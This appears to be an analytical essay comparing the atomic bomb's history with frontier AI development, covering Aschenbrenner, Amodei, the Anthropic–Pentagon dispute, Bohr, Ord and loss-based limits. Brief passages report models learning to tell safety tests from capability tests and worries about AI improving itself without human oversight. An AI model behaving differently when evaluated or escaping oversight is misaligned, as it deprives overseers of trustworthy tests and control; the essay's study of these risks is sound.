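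He also thinks that only a government could keep foreign spies out, protect the data centres from attack, and stop hostile countries from building superintelligence. A single merged project could use part of its lead to work on safety, which competing companies could not easily agree to do.

Aschenbrenner expects the companies to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without soldiers marching into the laboratories. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He concedes that private companies would be closer to this weapon than they have ever been to nuclear arms, since no company may possess a finished warhead.

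### What the first project was like

Aschenbrenner insists that he is mainly describing what will happen, but he also calls the project the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such a forecast helps bring about the dangerous world it describes. It draws on research by Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they preferred to treat them as threats to the nation, to be met with armed force and deterrence. The reply argues that if American officials hear that superintelligence will be the decisive weapon, they will prepare to get it first, and Chinese officials will notice those preparations.

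In 1941 it took a report by British scientists and a good deal of lobbying to move officials, so what experts tell a government can matter very much. This counts against a reply Aschenbrenner could make, that officials will work things out without his help. He has had a large audience and a financial interest in the subject. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, describes a $1.5 billion hedge fund and influence from Silicon Valley to Washington.

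The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model for anyone who trusts in checks and balances, because its secrecy prevented most of them from operating. Almost nobody in Congress knew what it was for. Truman learned its purpose only when he became president, after nearly three months as vice president. Groves decided which of his scientists' opinions reached his superiors, and he held back Szilard's petition until it was too late. The secrecy also failed to stop Fuchs from passing the design to Moscow. Aschenbrenner mentions Congress's ignorance in a footnote and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders. That would be an improvement, but senators can do little to supervise work they are not allowed to discuss.

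Aschenbrenner proposes to bring in allies through something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact of August 1943 in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their atomic work. Each promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He thinks the alliance could include Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and the Asian countries that make chips. But in 1946 Congress cut off nearly all exchange of atomic information, even with Britain, whose scientists had shown that a bomb was feasible. The British had to build their own, which they tested in 1952. An ally that contributes researchers to an American project would want firmer guarantees than the Quebec Agreement gave.

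### Amodei's two fears

Amodei agrees with Aschenbrenner about rivalry between countries more than his reputation might suggest. His optimistic essay of October 2024, "Machines of Loving Grace", proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build quickly and keep adversaries from catching up, then share the benefits with countries that supported it. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner also cites it. The programme did not always lead to restraint, since India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water.

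Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described the plan in more detail. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend one another, and renounce AI-powered repression at home. Each would keep control of its own affairs, and other countries could join once they met the standards. He thinks a country even three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

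In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American interests, mainly because nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, so the side that builds it first would lose too. *Current Affairs* attacks the plan from the left, as a simplistic division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, written by a man who arms the American military. Tegmark's objection is more damaging because, if he is right about control, it hardly matters how good the democracies are.

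Amodei disagrees with Aschenbrenner about who should hold this power within a democracy. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* names a dictator and a rogue company among those who might use AI to seize power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he rejected domestic mass surveillance and propaganda absolutely. He considered autonomous weapons a harder case, and worried mainly that too few people would have "fingers on the button".

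The June essay explains this worry. A government that wants to turn an army on its own citizens has to consider that soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas a fleet of drones might obey. Amodei therefore suggests giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and banning such weapons from domestic use altogether. He thinks companies need watching too, and cites the East India Company, a trading firm that acquired many of the powers of a state.

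Emily Chang asked him that month, in *Inside Anthropic*, why the government would let a private company control something so powerful. Amodei said he shared the concern. Every earlier powerful technology, he said, had come from government or been built by it, citing nuclear weapons, the internet, GPS and mobile phones. He said AI had come from private companies and government had become involved late, which he called "a dangerous and unstable situation" that he would not have chosen. But he did not want the government to take over Anthropic. He was scornful of people in Silicon Valley who had opposed even the mildest rules and then, at the first real danger, wanted the state to seize everything.

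His history is too neat. Private inventors and companies developed the railway, electric light, the aeroplane and the mobile phone. Even the bomb began with university physicists and a patent Szilard took out for himself. Governments have often come late to powerful technologies, and have usually regulated them without taking them over.

Amodei recommends this. He wants an agency like the one that certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside testing of the largest models would be compulsory, and the agency could block a release that presents unacceptable risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control or runaway AI research. He doesn't yet want governments to treat the most capable models like weapons material. He says the time for that may come, perhaps fairly soon, and that he would then support stricter measures.

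### The dispute with the Pentagon

By 2026 Anthropic had been working with the American military for some time. It was among the first AI companies to supply classified networks, and in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a $200 million Pentagon contract. Amodei told Chang that he had opposed military work as a student, but that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the threat to Taiwan had changed his mind. He also said that a supplier should leave decisions about particular operations to the military.

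Anthropic's contracts ruled out two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th and kept both exceptions.

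Each side could present its position as modest, since the Pentagon was asking only for what the law allowed and Anthropic was withholding only two uses. But the law allows more than many people realise. As Amodei pointed out in his June essay, the government can buy Americans' personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and AI makes such analysis far more revealing. So a company could expect the Pentagon to obey the law and still have reason to refuse the clause.

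In response, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of its model, Claude, posed a "supply chain risk". Congress wrote the laws behind this label to protect government systems from sabotage. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night the deadline expired, accepting use of its models for all lawful purposes. Altman said the agreement also reflected two of OpenAI's principles, opposition to domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. After public criticism, the company tightened the wording on surveillance. The two principles sound much like Anthropic's, but OpenAI tied them to existing law and policy, which the government can change. Because the Pentagon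 found another supplier within hours, Anthropic's refusal restricted very little beyond the use of its own models.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A federal judge in California set aside one designation on 27 August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

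The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that they made no difference. Anthropic said it had no hidden switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version indefinitely. They also accepted the Pentagon's worry about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

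Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between giving in and becoming a national security threat.

Claude remains shut out for now, but Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to hear the case again. In its petition, the company said the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

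Kevin Roose argued that Amodei was not politically naive, since his favourite book is Rhodes's history. This is fair up to a point. A careful reader of Rhodes knows what Groves did with the petition and how little Bohr and Szilard achieved with high officials, and would hardly be shocked to find a defence secretary impatient with a supplier's scruples. Amodei had also written his limits into a contract before the quarrel began, which no one at Los Alamos could do. But knowing how such conflicts end does not help predict when one will come or how serious the consequences will be, and Roose's argument does not show that Amodei expected the government to label his company a danger to the country.

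The limits were also narrow. Bloomberg has reported that the military used Claude to help choose targets in the war with Iran, through software from the contractor Palantir. In February an American missile reportedly hit a girls' school there and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Chang asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part. He said that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, that a human had made the final decision, and that this kind of use did not cross Anthropic's red lines. A supplier may therefore not find out how its product was used, even if it has a contract and has firmly ruled out two uses.

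### Bohr's appeals

Bohr wanted the great powers to control the bomb together, which went further than limiting one government's use of it. He thought the bomb would otherwise make everyone less safe, and that its danger might persuade them to cooperate. The other powers' physicists could build one too, so secrecy would protect the Americans and British for a few years at most. He proposed that the two governments tell Stalin about the project, without technical details, before the bomb was ready and while the three countries were still allies. If they waited until they had used it, any offer to share control would look like a threat.

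Bohr reached the United States at the end of 1943 and explained this to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of President Roosevelt. Frankfurter told Roosevelt, and reported back that the president was very worried and willing for Bohr to sound out the British. Bohr went to London the following spring.

Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944, for about half an hour. Churchill spent much of it quarrelling with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. He thought the bomb was simply a bigger bomb that changed nothing in the principles of war, and that he and Roosevelt could settle any political difficulties as friends. When Bohr asked whether he might write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured to get a letter, but not about politics. Bohr complained afterwards that Churchill had scolded him and Cherwell like schoolboys.

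Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August went much better. They talked for over an hour. Roosevelt was charming, agreed that someone should approach the Soviet Union, and promised to take it up with Churchill, so Bohr left full of hope.

Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's house in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a short secret note. In it they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and seeking an international agreement. They also agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan, after careful consideration, and that officials should make sure Bohr was leaking nothing, particularly to the Russians. Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was close to committing a mortal crime.

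Bohr got a better hearing than Szilard ever did, from the only two men who could have approved his proposal, but he failed to persuade them. His standing as a physicist got him the meetings but gave him no authority on relations with Stalin. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so telling him would have given little away. It is less clear that he would have accepted international control. He had started his own project in 1942, and an invitation to share control of a weapon that only the Americans were close to having might well have looked like a trap.

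Some of Bohr's thinking survived in the American plan of 1946, which Oppenheimer did much to write. An international authority would own the uranium mines and every dangerous plant, leaving countries only the harmless work. If a government seized a plant, everyone else would see it at once and have perhaps a year to respond. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. Neither side gave way, and the plan failed. Bohr tried once more in June 1950 with an open letter to the United Nations calling for an open world. The Korean War began about two weeks later.

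### Who wants an agreement now

Some laboratory heads have asked for a part of this. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Hassabis has suggested something similar. That agency differs from what Bohr had in mind. It began work in 1957, after the plan for shared ownership had failed, and it inspects civilian sites while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. An equivalent for AI could usefully check smaller countries without changing the race between the United States and China.

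Amodei doubts that anyone can stop that race. At the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in 2025, he supported talks with China but was "not especially optimistic" about them, because the technology had too much economic and military value for either side to slow down significantly. According to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought limited measures against AI acting on its own might be possible, much as rivals have cooperated on nuclear safety. He said there might be room for more if strong evidence appeared that this danger was imminent.

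Bohr, by contrast, thought agreement would become harder once the weapon existed, because one side would have an advantage to protect and the other would want to catch up. The events of 1946 support him. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, and governments still failed to agree on how to control it. But fear did sometimes lead to agreements later. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in October 1962, and within a year they had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. This suggests that a fright may lead governments to accept limits on a weapon, though not to give it up.

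The people closest to Bohr's view mostly work outside the companies. Nate Soares wants governments to agree to stop, and the Effective Altruism Forum's contributor on AI governance found several practical lessons for arranging such an agreement in *Dark Sun* and *Arsenals of Folly*. One lesson from *Dark Sun* is that ordinary officials and businessmen will consider radical proposals when a technology frightens them. An industrial executive who helped write the 1946 plan admitted that it might seem too radical and too far beyond human experience, but said the same was true of the bomb. The contributor added that whether such a plan works depends on its details, especially how to check compliance and whether the controlled materials are as scarce as everyone assumes.

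*Arsenals of Folly* recounts that after the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, its negotiator told his American counterpart that his country would honour the deal but that the Americans would never do this to it again. The Soviet Union then spent some twenty-five years building up its arsenal. Amodei hopes that his coalition could become so strong that its adversaries would see the sense in joining. The Soviet example is a warning that adversaries who back down because they are weak may arm themselves instead.

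In the same volume, the Reykjavik talks of 1986 fail over whether the United States could test its missile shield outside the laboratory during the next ten years. The forum contributor thought that Gorbachev might have lost his job if he had conceded, and concluded that even powerful leaders who want an agreement have to persuade their own side to accept it. The contributor also distrusted some of the book's conclusions, because Rhodes's dislike of nuclear weapons leads him to accept weak evidence that they never gave their owners any advantage.

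Scientists who try to open a private channel between rivals also have trouble being believed. In September 1941 Heisenberg visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. He claimed after the war that he had hoped physicists on both sides might hold back from making bombs. Bohr came away alarmed, and remembered Heisenberg as confident that Germany would win. Heisenberg may have later changed his story to make himself look better, but even an honest offer would have been hard to believe from a man working for Hitler's army. A researcher today who wrote to a counterpart in a rival country to suggest that both slow down might meet the same suspicion.

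### Money and control

The state gave the Manhattan Project's scientists nearly everything they asked for except a say in what it did with the bomb. By the time Szilard and Franck's group objected, the Army owned the plants and the bombs and controlled the only route to the president.

The scientists had more success after the war. In the autumn of 1945 hundreds of them lobbied Congress against a bill that would have left the Army with a large role in atomic energy, and the law of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. Oppenheimer chaired its main scientific committee. Bohr and Szilard had not held a position like this, with regular access, secret information and a duty to give advice.

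*Dark Sun* recounts how, in October 1949, after the first Soviet test, the committee unanimously advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of that advice, after a hearing at which Teller testified against him.

Anthropic had more protection than Oppenheimer because it owned its models, had other customers and could take the government to court. It has survived the Pentagon's label with its business intact. But it could not decide what the Pentagon did with AI, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else. If all four companies with Pentagon contracts had insisted on the same two exceptions, Hegseth would have had a much harder choice. A law against the two uses would go further, since it would bind the Pentagon whichever company it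 bought from.

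## How well the bomb's history fits an AI laboratory

Anthropic's independence from the government is only one of its differences from Los Alamos. Every lesson that people draw from the bomb depends on some similarity between the bomb and AI, but different lessons depend on different similarities, so a difference can invalidate one lesson without affecting another.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) is a careful attempt to work out what carries over from the bomb's history to new technologies. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared the five major powers that tried to build a bomb during the Second World War to see which obstacles had stopped which countries. He advised people to treat this history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. He expected companies to play a larger part next time, and he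 hoped for less of an arms race because the world was not close to total war and the new technologies were not weapons. The study came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies have since played the larger part he expected, but his hope for less of an arms race has held up less well.

### A weapon and a general tool

In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, Barak argued that the uncontrolled release of enormous energy can only destroy, so a more powerful bomb is simply more dangerous. AI can serve almost any goal, including defence against other people's AI. A self-driving car, for example, becomes safer as it becomes more capable. Attackers can use a model to find holes in software, but its maintainers can use the model to close those holes first, even in obscure code that nobody has had time to check. AI can also help design both germs and vaccines.

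Barak says it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, even if both have equally strong AI, and often they won't. While Anthropic held back its Mythos model, for example, some people had an ability that others lacked.

The contrast also shrinks when AI is compared with fission as a whole. Barak notes that fission has peaceful uses, and AI in general is more like fission than like a bomb. But people could separate the peaceful uses of fission from the dangerous ones fairly well, and the American plan of 1946 relied on this. With AI, the same model may help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. This weakens the case for copying Bohr's kind of agreement, because governments would have to ration something that nearly everyone wants. That demand also makes the eventual arrival of AI look even more inevitable than the bomb's.

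Rhodes's view of deterrence also complicates the contrast. An exploding bomb only destroys, but Rhodes told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that countries that wanted the bomb to increase their power found that it limited their power instead.

Barak's point counts against the belief that every gain in capability is a step towards disaster. But it does little to answer Tegmark's fear of losing control, because a system built for a good purpose is still dangerous if nobody can keep it to that purpose.

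### What the builders could predict

Barak was struck by how much easier the bomb was to predict than to build. Once physicists knew roughly how readily neutrons split uranium-235 and how much energy each split released, they could estimate on paper the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. Ord compares the British committee's report of July 1941 with what happened four years later.

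| | Estimate in 1941 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 10 kg | 64 kg, though less than half would have been enough |
| Explosion, in TNT | 3,600 tons | About 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |

The physics estimates were good enough to plan with, but the cost estimates were 40 to 70 times too low. Even the physics was easy only after someone had asked about the right kind of bomb. Before that, in May 1939, Francis Perrin in Paris had published an estimated critical mass of 44 tons.

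AI developers have almost the opposite problem. Scaling laws let them forecast a measure called pretraining loss fairly well, but nobody can derive from it what a model will be able to do. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability p to "chocolate". The loss is the average of −ln p over every word in a long text. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a word at one tenth adds 2.30. A lower loss means the model predicts text better, but it doesn't measure success at any task.

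In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared yardstick for safety standards. He also wrote that the intelligence of these systems comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software design, which is not how anyone at Los Alamos would have described fission.

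AI models can become more capable with little improvement in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

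In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but said it misses the effect of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

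Forecasters mostly extend past trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures because of models trained to reason. The method is respectable, but extending a curve doesn't show when the trend will change.

A recent bend in the loss curve shows the difficulty. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster. In Raschka's example, this means the typical probability that a model gives to the right word had been rising by 2 per cent a year and is now rising by 17 per cent. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong,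 suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the delayed progress arrived all at once, which would not be a lasting acceleration. Ord suspects a fault in the measurement. These explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2027, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

Predicting real work from test scores is harder still. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in its *Notes* that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the code changes that had passed a standard automated test. In November, METR reported that recent models are getting better at distinguishing safety tests from tests of ability, often because something in the test looks fake. This problem does not arise with plutonium, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

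All this weakens any claim that AI will reach a given power by a given date. It also makes Patel's "page 400" hard to locate, since nobody knows how much of AI's development is still to come. It doesn't weaken the case for dread and may strengthen it, because AI researchers, unlike the physicists, don't know what they are making.

The bomb's physicists could also check their worst fear. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that a bomb might be hot enough to start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea that could spread around the world. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The team did the calculations and concluded that it could not happen.

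Ord is not satisfied with this, because secrecy prevented any outside review and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb. He thinks they needed to be more than 99 per cent sure of having made no serious error. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. But a threefold error in the earlier calculations would matter only if the real margin of safety was about that small. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the physicists, who did check, and quotes an interview in which Hans Bethe, a leading theorist at Los Alamos, agreed that he had been completely certain. Bethe had done some of the calculations himself, however, so his confidence is not independent evidence.

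Still, Bethe and Ord had a calculation to argue about, whereas AI developers have none for the chance of losing control of a model. Barak complained in 2023 that people fill this gap with polls of scientists and invented percentages, which he called "cargo cult science". Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent is open to the same complaint.

### A date to aim at

The United States tested one bomb and dropped the next two within a month. Ord notes that another plutonium bomb would have been ready ten days after Nagasaki, so the decision was not quite the one-off it looks like now. But before 6 August 1945, one man could forbid a definite act, and Szilard could name that act in his petition.

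AI companies release one model after another, each somewhat better than the last, and more than a billion people use AI. No single release resembles the bombing of Hiroshima, and the laboratory employees who signed a petition in July 2026 could ask only for a slower pace. Gradual release makes it harder to follow the example of Szilard and Rotblat, because an employee who waits for an obvious moment to object may never see one. It also gives some support to Rhodes's comparison with coal and cars, because companies can correct many faults after users find them.

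But a model's abilities exist before its release. The charts Kaplan published include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. This could happen inside a company before any customer noticed a fault. Gradual release would not prevent it, so this part of the dread still applies.

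Pachocki's proposal would create a moment of decision that AI development now lacks. Laboratories would agree on limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan likes the idea but doubts that loss is a good measure, because a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, or shift its effort to reinforcement learning. He thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions, and says that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. The Trinity test showed within seconds that the bomb worked, and nobody has yet designed a test for AI that gives such a quick and clear result.

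### Owners, rivals and secrets

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected to the whole comparison in 2023, when the film *Oppenheimer* prompted calls for a Manhattan Project for AI. In *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argued that such a project needs a clear target. Oppenheimer saw what fission might lead to almost as soon as he heard of it, whereas AI developers are working towards something they cannot define. Building enormous factories while research continues makes sense only if you know what they should produce.

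Aschenbrenner could answer that AI companies know enough because they know that larger models work better. This is a good reason to build data centres, but a weaker one to put all the researchers into one project, which could commit everyone to the same mistake. In Ord's example from the war, German scientists mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and never rechecked, so they depended on scarce heavy water, whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. British scientists made the same mistake, but the Americans told them about it.

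Lambert also observed that many people on the Manhattan Project believed they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers pursue success even though it may hurt them. Investors who have paid for success keep the work going. This pressure from investors fits an industry in which, as Amodei complains, companies developed AI before governments got involved. But public money creates pressure too. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls that a terrible reason to drop a bomb.

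The forecast that AI will become a single state project, as the bomb did under the Army, is weaker because AI companies are privately owned and have many customers, and because there is no world war. Private ownership does not end the race, though, and adds commercial competition as a cause. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood.

Lambert's most practical objection is that AI training is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear material gives off radiation, while training a model looks much like any other heavy computing. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector outside it cannot easily tell what the chips are doing. The largest training runs are also not the only ones that matter. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶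 calculations each to train, often far fewer.

The bomb became harder to police in a similar way. Wartime engineers gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium, but small teams made them work after the war, and Ord estimates they were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Lambert's contrast is therefore weaker for later decades than for 1945. People seeking an agreement on AI can still learn from nuclear inspection, but mostly from its later, more difficult years.

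He worried more about how the comparison and the money were affecting research. AI scientists were posting papers online before review, exaggerating results to attract attention on social media, and losing access to work that companies no longer published. A vague sentence in a company's paper could misdirect a lot of investment. Los Alamos-style secrecy would make all of this worse. The loss figures of 2026 help a little, though Mowshowitz warns that companies measure loss differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

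### What carries over

Secrecy may not even work, since people in closed laboratories told Lambert that most new ideas got out within eighteen months. Ord's separate estimate for the wartime programmes is two months to two years. He concludes that a laboratory cannot build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards, because rivals will catch up before it has finished. This seems to me the most useful point in his study, and it holds whether the rivals are armies or companies.

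Ord also found that individuals could matter a great deal. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the British report away, and his scientists did not learn of it until Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. This supports the readers who stress personal responsibility, but Ord cautions that a list of influential people naturally favours those whose actions happened to work. He also judges that the scientists' efforts to steer events did not obviously do good overall.

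Ord also noticed that people can mean opposite things by caution. In 1939 Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. He says the same misunderstanding came up at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers assumed slow progress and safety experts assumed fast progress.

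That March, Fermi, Szilard and Teller met in New York to decide whether to publish their work on the chain reaction. Fermi wanted to, but Szilard and Teller outvoted him and he accepted the result. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had made no such agreement. It published in *Nature* in March and April, and on 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Any limit that AI laboratories set for themselves will have the same weakness, because one capable laboratory outside the agreement can break it.

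## Did the reading change how the laboratories work?

Szilard and his colleagues tried to stop publishing before any government told them to. AI laboratories have since adopted secrecy of their own, along with a strong sense of mission and some public promises of restraint. These practices resemble what Rhodes describes, but staff may not have learned them from his book.

### Three explanations

The books may have changed how staff think. Or the laboratories may attract people who already think that way and therefore enjoy reading about the bomb. Or people may use the history to justify choices they made for other reasons, such as money or rivalry. These explanations lead to different predictions.

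| | The books taught staff | The laboratories attract the like-minded | The history justifies other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | The reading | The views | The choice |
| Who mentions the history | The people who made a decision, when they explain it | People describing themselves and their colleagues | People defending a choice to outsiders |
| What happens when a practice becomes expensive | Staff cite the history as a reason to keep it | They keep it if their views are strong enough | They drop it and stop mentioning the history |

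More than one can be true. Someone who joined Anthropic already afraid of AI could still learn a particular tactic from Szilard.

An influence counts as documented here if someone involved has said, or shown in writing, that the history shaped what they did. It is plausible if the timing and content fit but nobody has confirmed it, and a resemblance if something else explains the practice at least as well. No employee of a frontier laboratory appears to have said publicly that Rhodes's book changed a decision, so few influences will count as documented.

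### The graphite measurement

The strongest argument for secrecy in Rhodes's history concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Graphite was cheap, while the alternative, heavy water, was scarce. In 1940 Fermi measured how readily the carbon in graphite absorbs neutrons and got an encouraging result, which Szilard asked him not to publish. Szilard recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper" and thought the request absurd. George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia University, took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave way.

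In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, so the German physicists turned to heavy water. Rhodes thinks the secrecy came just in time to keep them from learning that graphite, a cheap moderator, worked.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the usual account of Bothe's mistake, which Ord also repeats. Physicists on both sides let neutrons spread through graphite and calculated the absorption from

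σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ is how readily an atom absorbs a neutron, σₛ is how readily it deflects one, N is the number of atoms in a given volume, and L measures how far the neutrons get. Both sides used about 4 barns, the usual unit, for σₛ, but the modern value is 4.93. Using the modern value lowers Bothe's absorption figure for his graphite from 9.2 to 7.7 thousandths of a barn, still far above the 3.15 of pure carbon.

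The rest of the gap came from impurities, mainly boron. Bothe had tried to allow for them by burning a sample and testing the ash, but much of the boron escapes when graphite burns. Fermi tested the ash of his own graphite that same month and also missed more than half the boron. His 1940 figure for carbon, 3.0, was nearly right, but almost certainly because of errors in his experiment.

Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941. The army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the uranium work in February 1942, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Germany's imports of it from America had ended in January 1940, and its steelmakers badly needed other kinds of coke. The Americans were luckier and found an exceptionally pure supply at an oil company in Pennsylvania. Park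 and colleagues conclude that Germany gave up on graphite for sensible reasons.

They don't discuss secrecy, but their findings suggest that it explains much less of Germany's failure. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's result that the problem was their graphite, not carbon itself. But Hanle told them this three months after Bothe's experiment, and they still had no clean coke. A published American success might have persuaded the German army to try harder, so secrecy may have helped a little. But Germany never built the industry that a bomb required, and a better moderator would not have changed that.

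Keeping another idea secret in 1940 had even less effect. That May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard whether he should withhold a paper on getting atomic energy from uranium-238, an idea that pointed towards plutonium. German physicists came up with the idea anyway, and the German army's 1942 review praised it.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for security

Aschenbrenner retells the graphite story in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, citing pages in Rhodes. He writes that the Germans could not correct Bothe's error because Fermi had kept quiet, and that choosing heavy water "ultimately doomed" their effort. This is stronger than the evidence allows, though he was following the standard account.

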